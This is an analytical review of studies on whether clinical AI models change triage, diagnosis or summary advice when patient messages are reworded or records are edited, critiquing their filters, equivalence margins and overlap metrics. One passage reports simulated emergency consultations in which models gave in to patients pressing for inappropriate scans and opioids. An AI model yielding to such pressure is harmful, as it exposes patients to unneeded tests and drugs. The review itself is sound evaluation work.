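Some physicians must have read the same case at least twice, although Gourabathina and colleagues report that no physician saw two versions of the same case. The roughly 220 cases with tone edits each had five versions, with three readers per version. Each case therefore needed 15 readings, but there were only ten physicians. If physicians recognised a case, they may have repeated their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

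### Keeping only the cases where physicians did not change

Gourabathina and colleagues tried to remove the cases in which a rewrite had changed the medical content. Their filter works separately for each edit and each of the three decisions:

1. Take the majority decision of the three physicians who read the original.
2. Take the majority decision of the three who read the rewrite.
3. Keep the case if the two decisions match, and drop it if they differ.
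4. Score each model on the originals of the kept cases and on their rewrites, and subtract the first score from the second.

Step 4 matters because the kept cases tend to be easier. Comparing a model's score on the rewrites of those cases with its score on all the originals would understate how much the rewording lowers the score.

The filter removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the decision. The table shows the changes in the remaining cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four edits.

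| Reader | Overall | Self-management | Visit | Tests and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 |

(The paper's summary table gives −12.5 for DeepSeek on visits. Its detailed results average −22.5, which is also the only value that fits the overall figure of −14.2.)

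The filter keeps only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, so their average could hardly have moved far. Their +0.8 is therefore not independent evidence that they ignore wording. The models' figures are more informative because the filter did not use the models' answers.

GPT-4o's overall figure combines small effects with larger ones. On the kept cases, it lost about 1.4 points when the patient's gender was swapped, about 2.1 when gender was removed, and about 5.4 under each of the tone edits. Its loss under colourful language fell by nearly half when the filter removed the cases on which the physicians' majority had changed.

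For the decision about a visit, the filter removed 26 cases with colourful language. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o agreed with the original physicians on about 24 of them before the edit and on fewer than ten afterwards. In most of these cases, the model and the physicians changed their decision together. Random disagreement between physicians would not produce that pattern. Either the rewrite altered something medically relevant, or tone influenced the physicians in the same way as the model.

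### A small net change can hide many changed answers

MedGemma's accuracy changes the least in the table, but accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 148 of 200 decisions right, and an edit then makes 15 right answers wrong and 13 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, although 14% of the decisions have changed. MedGemma started with a low score, so it has many wrong answers that an edit can turn into right ones. To measure stability directly, the study would need to report how often each model's answer changed, whether or not the first answer was correct.

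DeepSeek's accuracy on visits fell by 21 to 24 points under each of the four edits. Surprisingly, swapping "he" for "she" lowered it about as much as changing the tone of a whole message. Something common to all the rewritten texts, such as a side effect of passing them through GPT-4o, may have caused the drop. A control in which GPT-4o copied each message unchanged could have tested this.

### What an unchanged yes or no leaves open

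In an appendix, Gourabathina and colleagues call the remaining losses a "conservative lower bound" on the models' sensitivity to surface features. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent.

In one example, a cancer patient writes about a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing, and asks whether it is a side effect of treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient has "some difficulty" and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted to see the patient and order a test or referral in both versions, but four of the five models recommended neither in the uncertain version.

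The models' new answer is hard to defend, since a week of painful swallowing in a cancer patient needs attention even if the difficulty is mild. But "some difficulty" suggests a milder symptom than "difficulty". A physician who was 95% sure that the first patient needed a visit and 80% sure about the second would answer "yes" for both, and the filter would keep the case. The physicians might still have differed on how soon to see each patient, but the study did not ask about that.

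So the filter shows only that models changed their decisions when most physicians did not, which is a narrower claim than the one in the appendix. It does not show whether the models reacted to style alone or overreacted to a slight change in meaning, though either would be a fault in a case as clear as this one.

The models also changed their answers in both directions. Another patient, who had stomach pain, had eaten something "somewhat spicy" for lunch in the original and "possibly spicy" in the uncertain version. The physicians saw no need for a test or referral for either version, but all five models switched from "no" to "yes". Making the models more cautious would not fix both errors.

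The yes-or-no format is also limiting because a sensible doctor sometimes prefers to wait. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) let a clinician defer the decision, and in one case the clinician did so because only time would show whether the symptoms would subside. The model had given a definite answer in that case. When a model is almost equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", a tiny edit may flip its answer even when its fuller advice would hardly have changed.

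All five models in *Sense and Sensitivity* are also well behind the best available in late 2026. Their losses show that the problem existed in models that matched physicians on the originals. They don't show how large the problem is in frontier models, which a separate study of 400 hospital cases tested.

### Why typing errors may matter less than tone

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with different edits. They introduced typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, such as "deed" for "did", or deleted words. They tested each edit at three levels on a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older and much smaller medical language model. The models had to identify the emotion in a tweet, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions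 about discharge summaries.

In the main result, performance improved or stayed stable in 151 of 270 conditions (56%), counting a fall of up to 5% as stable. Joshi and colleagues reached 270 by counting each condition three or four times, once for each measure of performance. Counting each condition once leaves 72, of which 40 were stable or improved.

| Edit | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
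|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Words that sound the same | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The nominal rates of typing errors were high, at 10%, 30% and 50%, compared with 3% of characters in *The Medium is the Message*. Performance held up in 15 of the 24 conditions, which is impressive.

A likely reason is that a typing error usually leaves enough of a word to recognize it. "Diabtes" almost certainly means diabetes, and the rest of the sentence helps. Joshi and colleagues also found that errors often fell on words that did not matter for the task, and that performance declined when they fell on important medical terms. Deletion is worse because it can remove a fact, so it is closer to changing the content than the wording.

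Words that set the tone, such as "some", "possibly" and "really", indicate how severe a symptom is or how sure the patient feels. A model cannot correct them as it would a misspelling, and it may have good reason to take them into account. The mistake in the swallowing example was to give them too much weight. Triage also depends on a threshold, so a slight shift in apparent severity can reverse the answer, whereas tone does not change whether an abstract is about liver disease.

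The first of Gourabathina's studies applied both typing errors and colourful language to the same messages, so their effects can be compared directly. Typing errors changed self-management decisions about half as often as colourful language did (7.0 points against 12.9). Colourful language also raised the rate at which models moved a patient from professional care to self-management by 6.5 points, while typing errors raised it by 1.0, which was not statistically significant.

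However, typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7 points in a separate part of the same study, where models had to name the disease in exam and dermatology cases. The effect seems to depend on the task, the model and which words are misspelled.

A better score after an edit can also be misleading. Joshi and colleagues describe an abstract on gallbladder cancer that the answer key files under digestive diseases. A model classified it under tumours, which was sensible but counted as wrong. When errors kept the model from reading the most important word in the text, "carcinoma" or "cancer", it switched to digestive disease and its score improved.

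## An equivalence test on 400 hospital cases with frontier models

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) tested whether changing a patient's register, or manner of speaking, affects the diagnoses made by frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Xia concluded that it does not when the model receives the whole case at once. Supporting a claim of no effect requires an equivalence test rather than the usual test for a difference.

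### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the results would be unlikely if rewording had no effect. If they would not be, rewording may have no effect, or the study may be too small to detect one. For example, the pilot study *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication* reports that the persona a model adopted had no measurable effect on the quality of its answers. The pilot included no formal equivalence analysis, so a modest effect is still possible.

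In an equivalence test, researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as negligible. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

Suppose rewording lowers the overlap ratio by an average of 0.02 in a test on 20 patients, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.06. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But a fall of 0.10 is also plausible, so the test does not show equivalence with a margin of 0.05. If the same average fall appeared in 400 patients, the interval would shrink to about −0.038 to −0.002. The difference would then be statistically significant, but the results would count as equivalent because the whole interval is within the margin.

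The method comes from drug testing. Xia cites a 1987 paper by Schuirmann on how to show that two products deliver the same amount of a drug to the body.

### The cases and their six versions

Xia took 400 cases from the outpatient and emergency departments of a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine. Each was a first visit with a complete record and a definite diagnosis. The cases cover 35 common conditions in seven specialties.

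Each case has a neutral version in standard medical prose and five reworded versions, one each for a patient who is very polite, poorly educated, very anxious, a dialect speaker, or well informed about health. The polite version adds apologies and hedges, and the anxious one adds repetition and fears of the worst.

Xia intended all five edits to preserve meaning. Before the rewriting, each case was given a list of facts: when the problem began, what set it off, the main symptom, any accompanying symptoms, and important symptoms the patient did not have. Any rewrite that departed from the list was redone. Xia reports 100% agreement with the lists, but that follows from rejecting every version that disagreed. The lists had no separate entry for severity, so a version that made the pain sound worse might have passed.

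Bilingual clinical staff translated the 2,400 Chinese texts into English. Eight models then answered each of the 4,800 texts three times, producing 115,200 answers. Each answer had to give one main diagnosis, up to three alternatives, the next investigations and treatment, and any warning signs needing urgent attention.

The models received only six fields from each record, although Xia describes this as submitting a complete record. The fields were sex, age band, hospital department, type of visit, main complaint and history of the current illness, which left out past illnesses and examination findings. The neutral English text was typically about 417 characters long. The department was also a useful hint, since "cardiology" next to a description of chest pain narrows the possible diagnoses.

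### What changed and what did not

For the five most capable models, the repeat-run baseline was 0.640, the average overlap between two answers to the same unchanged Chinese text. Xia reports a temperature of 0 throughout, although that setting may not have applied to every model. The baseline includes variation between runs either way.

The table shows how much lower the overlap was when one answer came from the neutral version and the other from a reworded one.

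| Version | Median length (Chinese characters) | Change from baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 116 | – | – |
| Very polite | 191 | −0.0147 | −0.0256 to −0.0037 |
| Low education | 119 | −0.0066 | −0.0173 to 0.0042 |
| Very anxious | 179 | −0.0161 | −0.0272 to −0.0051 |
| Dialect | 114 | −0.0132 | −0.0241 to −0.0023 |
| High health literacy | 164 | −0.0038 | −0.0146 to 0.0070 |

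For two answers of equal length, the largest change amounts to sharing about 77% of their text instead of 78%. All five intervals lie inside Xia's margin of 0.05, as do the intervals for all 25 combinations of model and version. The English results were similar.

Three of the five intervals exclude zero, so the polite, anxious and dialect versions probably did change the answers slightly, although Xia attributes these small differences to random fluctuation. All five effects are negative, although Xia calls their direction inconsistent. The figures support the claim that the changes in overlap were small, but not the claim that there were none.

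Accuracy also varied little. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of correct main diagnoses across the six versions, and how often a model gave the same main diagnosis in all three runs.

| Model | Correct in Chinese (%) | Correct in English (%) | Same diagnosis in three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1 | 98.0–98.9 | 95.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2 | 98.4–99.3 | 93.4 |
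| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8 | 97.2–97.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8 | 93.9–95.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0 | 92.2–94.3 | 79.8 |

Xia left the other three models out of the main analysis because their diagnoses varied so much between runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same diagnosis in all three runs in 58.0% of cases, Google's small Gemma 3 4B in 27.3%, and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical version, in 17.8%.

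Rewording the case changed the text of Gemini 4 Carbon's main diagnosis about as often as running the same case again. The text differed between the neutral and low-education versions in 22 of 400 cases (5.5%). Gemini's three repeat runs were not unanimous in 8.0% of cases, which means that between 5.3% and 8.0% of pairs of runs differed. The paper does not make this comparison, but it may be the best evidence for Xia's conclusion.

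### A word count under the name of semantic similarity

The overlap score that Xia calls "semantic similarity" compares wording rather than meaning. It is the Jaccard index of the words in two English answers, or of the pairs of neighbouring characters in two Chinese answers. It therefore gives a dangerous change no more weight than a harmless one.

Suppose two English answers each contain 120 distinct words and share 94 of them, for an overlap of 0.644. If "urgent" becomes "routine" in one answer, they share 93 and the overlap is 0.633. That drop of 0.011 would be well inside the margin even if the same change occurred for every patient. The English score also ignores words shorter than three letters, so "no urgent referral" and "urgent referral" would count as identical.

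Among the excluded models, a higher overlap score did not mean a more consistent diagnosis. MedGemma had the highest overlap between repeat runs of all eight models, 0.694 in Chinese, but was the least likely to repeat its main diagnosis. DeepSeek had the lowest overlap, 0.548, but repeated its main diagnosis three times as often as MedGemma. MedGemma also wrote the shortest answers, which may have left less room for the wording to vary.

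The accuracy score also depends on matching text. An English diagnosis counted as correct if at least 60% of its words overlapped with those of the reference diagnosis. "Coronary artery disease, unstable angina" shares four of its five words with "coronary artery disease, stable angina", so it would pass, although unstable angina is an emergency and stable angina usually is not. For Chinese, Xia checked whether one diagnosis contained the other. The Chinese term for unstable angina is the term for stable angina with one extra character in front, so a model that wrote "unstable angina" could get credit when the right answer was "stable angina". Xia reports no such errors, but neither rule would catch them.

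### Where the margins came from

A good equivalence margin is based on the harm that a change in the model's advice could cause. A hospital might decide, for example, that rewording a record must not change the advised urgency for more than one patient in 1,000, and then look for a study large enough to test that limit.

Xia based the margin on statistical noise instead, setting it at roughly three times the width of the 95% interval around the repeat-run baseline, which was about 0.015. But that width reflects how precisely the study measured the average, which depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases instead of 400, the interval would have been about twice as wide and the same rule would have given a margin of about 0.09, so a smaller, less informative study would have had an easier test to pass.

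Xia also says that the margin was fixed in advance, but the stated rationale for the margin uses the width of the baseline interval, which nobody could know before running the models. The paper mentions neither a pilot run nor a registered protocol.

The margin for accuracy was 3 percentage points. That is generous for a model that gets 98% of cases right, because a 3-point fall would raise its error rate from 2% to 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon met the margin for every version.

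Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol did not pass the equivalence test in five combinations of model and version, where the interval extended past the margin by up to 1.83 points. A difference of 4.8 points, or about 19 patients in 400, is therefore still plausible in at least one of them. Xia responds that accuracy is "better judged on effect magnitude", since no average difference was larger than 2.67 points. But this abandons the rule that makes an equivalence test useful, which is that the whole interval must fall within the margin. Under that rule, the study established neither equivalent accuracy nor a meaningful difference for those five combinations.

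### The keyword measure and its false alarm

Researchers often check whether a model has kept the facts of a case by searching its answer for keywords from the record. When Xia did this with the lists of facts, the search found 37.1% of the facts for the neutral version and 30.3% for the low-education version, a drop of 6.85 percentage points before rounding (p < 0.0001).

Nearly all of the loss came from one kind of fact.

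| Kind of fact | Found, neutral (%) | Found, low education (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptom | 40.4 | 10.7 |
| Accompanying symptoms | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| What set it off | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Symptoms the patient did not have | 30.1 | 25.8 |
| When it began | 23.1 | 18.0 |

The keywords came from standard medical terms, such as "retrosternal crushing pain". When the patient described "a heavy pressure in the chest", the models tended to repeat that phrase, so the search found no match even though the answer still mentioned the symptom. The high-literacy version was 41% longer than the neutral one but kept the medical terms, and it showed a difference of only 0.05 points. Input length had almost no correlation with the share of facts found.

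This is a persuasive explanation for the main symptom. The error comes from the choice of keywords rather than from chance, so a larger study would have made the false loss look more certain without removing the error.

Even when the input used standard terms, the models' answers included only 37.1% of the keywords, presumably because the instructions asked for a diagnosis and a plan, not a summary of symptoms. A missing keyword therefore doesn't imply that the model overlooked the corresponding fact.

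The explanation is less certain for the last two rows, where the share fell by 4.3 and 5.1 points. Those losses could also be changes in wording, such as "a fortnight" for "two weeks", but Xia does not report that anyone read a sample of the answers to check. Xia recommends that future studies judge meaning with human readers or a model that checks whether one statement follows from another. The paper itself relies on word and character overlap to show that the loss was false.

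That overlap fell by only 0.007 for the low-education version, although the models clearly described the main symptom differently in many answers. The description of one symptom is a small part of a long answer, so changing it hardly affects the overlap.

### What an average over 400 patients can hide

If rewording had no effect for most patients but cut the overlap from 0.64 to 0.30 for others, about 40 of the 400 answers could fall that far before the interval for the average reached the equivalence margin.

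Xia did look at individual cases for Gemini 4 Carbon, comparing the neutral and low-education versions. The lowest overlap was 0.459 and the median was 0.664, so no case showed a collapse of that size. Xia judged that all 22 changes in the main diagnosis were only differences in detail, and found no substantive difference in any case.

This check is more informative than the average, but it covers only one model and one kind of rewording. Also, although it found no serious change in 400 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. In a hospital that sees 100,000 such patients a year, that could be up to 750 people.

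Some differences in detail may also matter. In Xia's example, one answer is "coronary artery disease, stable angina" and the other adds "single-vessel disease", meaning only one of the heart's arteries is narrowed. Doctors normally need imaging of the arteries to know that. The models received no separate imaging results, so the extra detail was a guess unless the patient's history mentioned an earlier scan.

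The cases made stability easier to achieve. Xia acknowledges that the result applies only to common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information, and that the models recognise such cases almost perfectly. If a model strongly favours one diagnosis, a change of tone is unlikely to overturn it. The study did not test rare diseases, vague complaints or incomplete records, which would leave more diagnoses plausible.

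### Does conversation explain the earlier findings?

Xia's study responds to *Impact of Patient Communication Style on Agentic AI-Generated Clinical Advice in E-Medicine* (Omar, Gorenshtein and colleagues, 2026), which reported that a patient's style changes the advice an AI agent gives. According to Xia, that study involved a conversation with the patient, covered relatively few styles, and did not separate changes in diagnosis from changes in wording.

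Xia proposes that conversation explains the difference, because phrasing can change which question an agent asks next, and therefore which facts it learns. When a model receives all the facts at once, phrasing can affect only how it reads them. None of the 115,200 answers involved a follow-up question, so Xia did not test this explanation.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. The researchers turned 1,387 medical exam cases into interviews between a model playing the doctor and another playing the patient. They kept the facts of each case the same but varied the patient's education, emotional tone, fluency and occupation. Diagnostic accuracy rose by about 7 to 8 points from the least to the most educated patient, and fell when the patient spoke broken English. Emotional tone had only a modest effect.

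In one example, a patient with heart failure talks about eating too much salt, and the doctor model diagnoses a vague digestive problem. When the patient instead leads with rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asks about breathlessness when lying down and reaches the right diagnosis. Xia describes this mechanism.

A simpler explanation for part of the education effect is that educated patients volunteered more, which may have raised accuracy even if the doctor model's questions were no better. The instructions for the patient with medical training allowed suggestions of possible diagnoses, and the sample speech for an abdominal case names acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The patient model did not have the answer, but it could infer one from the symptoms and tell the doctor model. Educated patients also gave longer, more organised replies.

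Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 wrong diagnoses and found that in 30% the model had never asked the decisive questions. In 40%, the model hedged or gave general advice even after it had learned enough, so better questions would not fix those cases.

Conversation also lets patients push for what they want. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,875 emergency consultations in which patients pressed 20 models for inappropriate care. Individual models gave in at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. The models agreed to 38.8% of requests for scans and 25.0% of requests for opioids. An anxious patient might get different advice by insisting, whatever questions the model asks.

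Other studies also find an effect in conversation. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from a study of 2,053 real chatbot conversations. Human graders distinguished the simulated conversations from real ones with only 55% accuracy. Using five types of patient and 1,164 clinician-graded cases, they found that communication style could significantly change how urgent four models rated a patient's need for care. *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, an MIT IMES article on the first of Gourabathina's studies, also reports that inconsistencies became more pronounced in conversation.

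However, conversation cannot be the whole explanation, because in Gourabathina's studies tone also changed models' decisions when they received a single message and asked no questions. Those models were older than Xia's, and they decided whether a patient should come in or have a test, not what the diagnosis was. Either difference could account for the conflicting results. Xia's models also wrote treatment plans and warning signs, but the accuracy score did not cover them. Clinicians could grade those parts of the existing answers to find out whether the advice stayed as stable as the diagnosis. To test the effect of conversation, researchers would need to give the same models the same reworded cases both as a complete text and as an interview.

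## Edits that change or add clinical content

A model that returns the same text whatever the record contains has a perfect overlap ratio, but it fails when an edit changes the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, as a simple example. For a patient who weighs 50 kg, the calculation is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. Changing the weight to 100 kg raises the dose to 3,000 units, so a model that still answers 1,500 gives half the correct dose.

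### The same verdict on a right note and a wrong one

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, measured how well models detect a change that matters, using pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence. One note contains an error, such as the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection, and the other has the correct statement. The model checks each note separately for an error. It gets credit for a pair only if it flags the note with the error and does not flag the other, so a coin toss for each note would get about 25% of pairs right.

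Thirteen of the 15 open models did worse than a coin flip at judging both notes in a pair correctly, averaged over four test sets in three languages. Coin flips are independent, but the models tended to give the two nearly identical notes the same verdict. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the wrong notes but cleared only 7.2% of the right ones, and it judged both correctly in 4.6% of pairs. Those figures imply that it gave both notes the same verdict in about 92% of pairs, a level of agreement that would look respectable in a rewording test.

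The usual accuracy scores may not show whether a model can tell a correct note from the version with an error. A program that flags every note has an F1 of 0.67 if half the notes contain errors, even though it gets no pair right. On one of the English test sets, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest pair scores.

When the models flagged both notes of a pair from that test set, the evidence they quoted from the note with the error matched the false sentence in about 70% of cases. This suggests that they often found the relevant sentence and that their weakness was mostly in judging whether it was true. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model from August 2025, got both notes right in 42.3% of the same pairs, against 24.3% for the best open model. Zhang and Beheshti did not test any model closer to the current frontier.

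### Tests with a known direction

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier paper with the same main title as the heparin study. Its method, CheckList, borrows from software testing the distinction between invariance tests, in which an edit should not change the output, and directional expectation tests, in which an edit should change the output in a known way.

They tried both on commercial programs that rate how positive a tweet is. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not affect the rating, but it did in 20.8% of cases for Google's program. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." should not make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases.

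Neither test needs an answer key, because the tester only has to know how the two outputs should compare. This is useful in medicine. For example, nobody knows a patient's exact chance of dying, but a model's estimate should not fall when the heart rate in her record is changed from 80 to 150.

Testers still need a reason to expect an edit to move the model's output in a particular direction. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes that they cite a clinical source for each expected direction, such as the international definition of sepsis, and choose the size of each edit by clinical convention. It also proposes checking the directions against real patient data, with clinicians involved, before using them to judge a model. A tester could defend an expected direction for only a few of the details added to the radiotherapy records, such as lymphoedema.

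### Changing one vital sign

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) built tests of expected change from 1,001 intensive-care notes written at a Boston hospital. They kept only what doctors knew at admission, then changed one value at a time: age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs. For example, one edit raises a heart rate from 94 to 120. They also made a short template version of each note that lists only the demographics and vital signs. In total, they generated 166,731 edited versions.

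Each vital sign was divided into ranges. For example, a heart rate of 51 to 90 counts as normal, 91 to 110 as high, and anything above 110 as very high. An edit that moves a value away from normal should raise the predicted risk of death and lengthen the predicted stay, and an edit towards normal should do the opposite.

The study scored the models in two ways. One was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

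PPL = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(t))

Here N is the number of tokens in the note, and P(t) is the probability the model assigned to token t. Perplexity rose as the edits became more severe in all seven models for which the researchers could get token probabilities. The models therefore assigned lower probability to notes with the new numbers, but this does not show that they could infer what those numbers meant for the patient.

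Perplexity rose more for the template notes, partly because they are shorter. If an edit halves the probability of one token and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by about 1.2% in a 60-token note but only 0.07% in a 1,000-token note.

The other score came from the models' predictions. Eight models, two of them trained on medical text, predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of their stay would fall into. The table gives averages over the eight models for edits to vital signs.

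| Prediction | Notes | Accuracy (%) | Predictions that flipped (%) | Moved the right way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Full | 62 | 4.4 | 67.1 |
| Death | Template | 84 | 21.9 | 87.9 |
| Length of stay | Full | 29 | 3.4 | 65.2 |
| Length of stay | Template | 26 | 29.0 | 81.0 |

The last column counts any movement in the model's probabilities, even if its final answer stayed the same. A model whose probabilities moved up or down at random would be right about half the time, so two-thirds on the full notes is a fairly weak result. The results looked better when Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues averaged the changes at each level of severity. More than 90% of the averages fell in the expected order, although about a third of the individual edits had moved the prediction the wrong way.

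The weaker response when the model sees full notes may be reasonable. A doctor who has read the patient's whole history would also give less weight to one reading than a doctor who has seen only that reading.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, shows that a model can score well even if its answers barely respond to edits. On the template notes it had the highest accuracy for predicting death, 93%, and the fewest flips, 1.6%. Only 7% of the patients died, so a program that predicts survival for everyone would also be about 93% accurate, and the model's precision, recall and F1 match that program's. Its probability of death moved the right way after 82.4% of edits, but a hospital that saw only the yes-or-no answer would not see those changes.

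A model's predictions can also shift in the expected direction after an edit and still be inaccurate. The models predicted length of stay with only 26% to 29% accuracy, when guessing among the four ranges, which were about equally common, would give 25%.

Some of the expected directions are doubtful too. The scale rates a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 120 to 139 as worse than one of 90 to 119. Few intensive-care doctors would worry more about a patient at 125 than one at 92, so a model could lose marks here for good judgement. Other edits produce impossible readings. The "very low" range for systolic pressure runs from 1 to 70, but the patients' average diastolic pressure (the lower figure) was 71. The study describes no rule to keep the upper figure above the lower one.

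Among the demographic edits, age had the largest effect, with longer predicted stays for older patients. Gender and ethnicity had smaller average effects but flipped up to 23% of predictions. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for White patients. Hospital data can contain real differences between groups that arose from unequal care, and a model that learned them could predict well and still treat patients unfairly. This complicates the expectation a tester might have that predictions should change with age but not with ethnicity.

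Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *CLIR-Bench*, using questions about series of intensive-care measurements. When they edited the measurements that determined the answer, the models' answers flipped in less than 1.2% of cases on average. The models had answered the original questions little better than chance, so the low figure probably reflects their difficulty with the data more than their stability.

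### An AI-written note in the record

Liu and colleagues used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive-care records, to test how AI-written text in the record affects a model that reads it later. Seven models read the notes from each stay and wrote the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened to the patient.

In one experiment, the researchers inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes into the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of text copied from the clinicians' own notes in the same places. When the insertions made up a quarter of the record, the model's hospital course was less similar to the clinician's with the AI summaries than with the copied text. The difference was 0.66 to 1.13 points out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.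 This effect is modest, about half the variation between repeat runs of a single summary, but it appeared in all seven models.

Liu and colleagues then had a model rewrite the copied notes in its own words. This did not detectably change ROUGE-L, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their style. When given the AI summaries, the model the study examined most closely, a version of Google's Gemma 4, made about four more claims per hospital course. The share of claims that the clinician's text supported fell by 3.7 points, while the share that it contradicted hardly changed. So the clinician had not mentioned most of the extra material, which could be clutter or useful.

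The other experiment used the pairs of records that differ only in an added, unconfirmed diagnosis. Some of these diagnoses often accompany the patient's main illness, and others rarely do. An automatic search found none of them elsewhere in the record. Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as carried over if it appeared in the summary of the edited record but not in the summary of the control record.

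The main Gemma model carried over 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five other models carried over between 5.8% and 31.2% of the related diagnoses and between 2.5% and 23.9% of the unrelated ones. The two models with the best accuracy ratings on the original records carried over the most diagnoses, so choosing a model by its rating would not have reduced the problem.

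Standard quality scores did not show any of this. Liu and colleagues compared summaries of records with and without the added diagnosis, making 70 comparisons of text similarity and rated quality. Only two had a 95% interval that excluded zero, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

It is debatable whether the models made a mistake. Their instructions were to write only from the notes and to keep any hedging, and at most 0.6% of summaries in any group presented the diagnosis as confirmed. A model that repeated "possible" was faithful to the record. But the next doctor may read only the summary and mistake one AI tool's guess for a colleague's suspicion.

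A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the edited record. Only 14 of the 24 additions were overcalls, meaning open diagnoses that the record did not support. Most of the other 10 were reasonable given the record, perhaps because the automatic search had missed conditions written under another name. The percentages above therefore include some cases where it was reasonable to mention the diagnosis.

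Seven of the 14 true overcalls carried over, and the clinician judged that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Because the researchers chose the sample so that their automatic check found a carried-over diagnosis in half the pairs, seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls carry over.

### Why one dangerous item barely changes the score

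Suppose a model's summary of the control record contains 40 statements, and its summary of the edited record contains the same 40 plus "possible pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung). The summaries share 40 of the 41 distinct statements, so their overlap is 40/41, or about 0.98.

Averaging over patients makes the diagnosis even harder to detect. If the diagnosis carried over for 24.6% of patients and nothing else changed, the average overlap would be 0.994. Even if it carried over for every patient, the average would fall by only 0.024, less than half the 0.05 that Xia's equivalence test allowed. Adding patients would not help, because it would only make the estimate of this small fall more precise.

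A tester can give important items more weight, then divide the total weight of the shared items by the total weight of all distinct items. If the embolism has a weight of 20 and every other statement a weight of 1, the overlap in the example drops to 40/60, or 0.67. Clinicians would have to set the weights, preferably before anyone sees the results. But averaging the weighted scores across patients can still hide a rare error. If this error occurred for one patient in 100 and the summaries for the other 99 matched fully, the average would be 0.997.

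It is safer to count separately each of the few items that could seriously harm a patient, such as a new diagnosis, a missing allergy or a changed dose. The tester records how many patients' outputs gained the item after the edit and how many lost it. Both counts are necessary when an item can appear or disappear by chance. If a model mentions something in half of its runs, it will appear in the second of two summaries but not the first 25% of the time, even with no edit. Liu and colleagues could rely mainly on gains because their control records were not supposed to mention the diagnosis.

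### A clinician's opinion in the input

Lopez, Everett and colleagues, in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026), also counted individual items and graded them by the harm they could do. Eight models in 21 configurations worked through 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models received each case alone, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps that included the correct diagnosis, or with a misleading list. The misleading list omitted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with mistakes an inexperienced doctor might plausibly make. Prompts with either list included instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

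On average, the expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4. Some of the gain may be copying, since the expert's list included the correct diagnosis. The loss from the misleading list ranged from none for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model.

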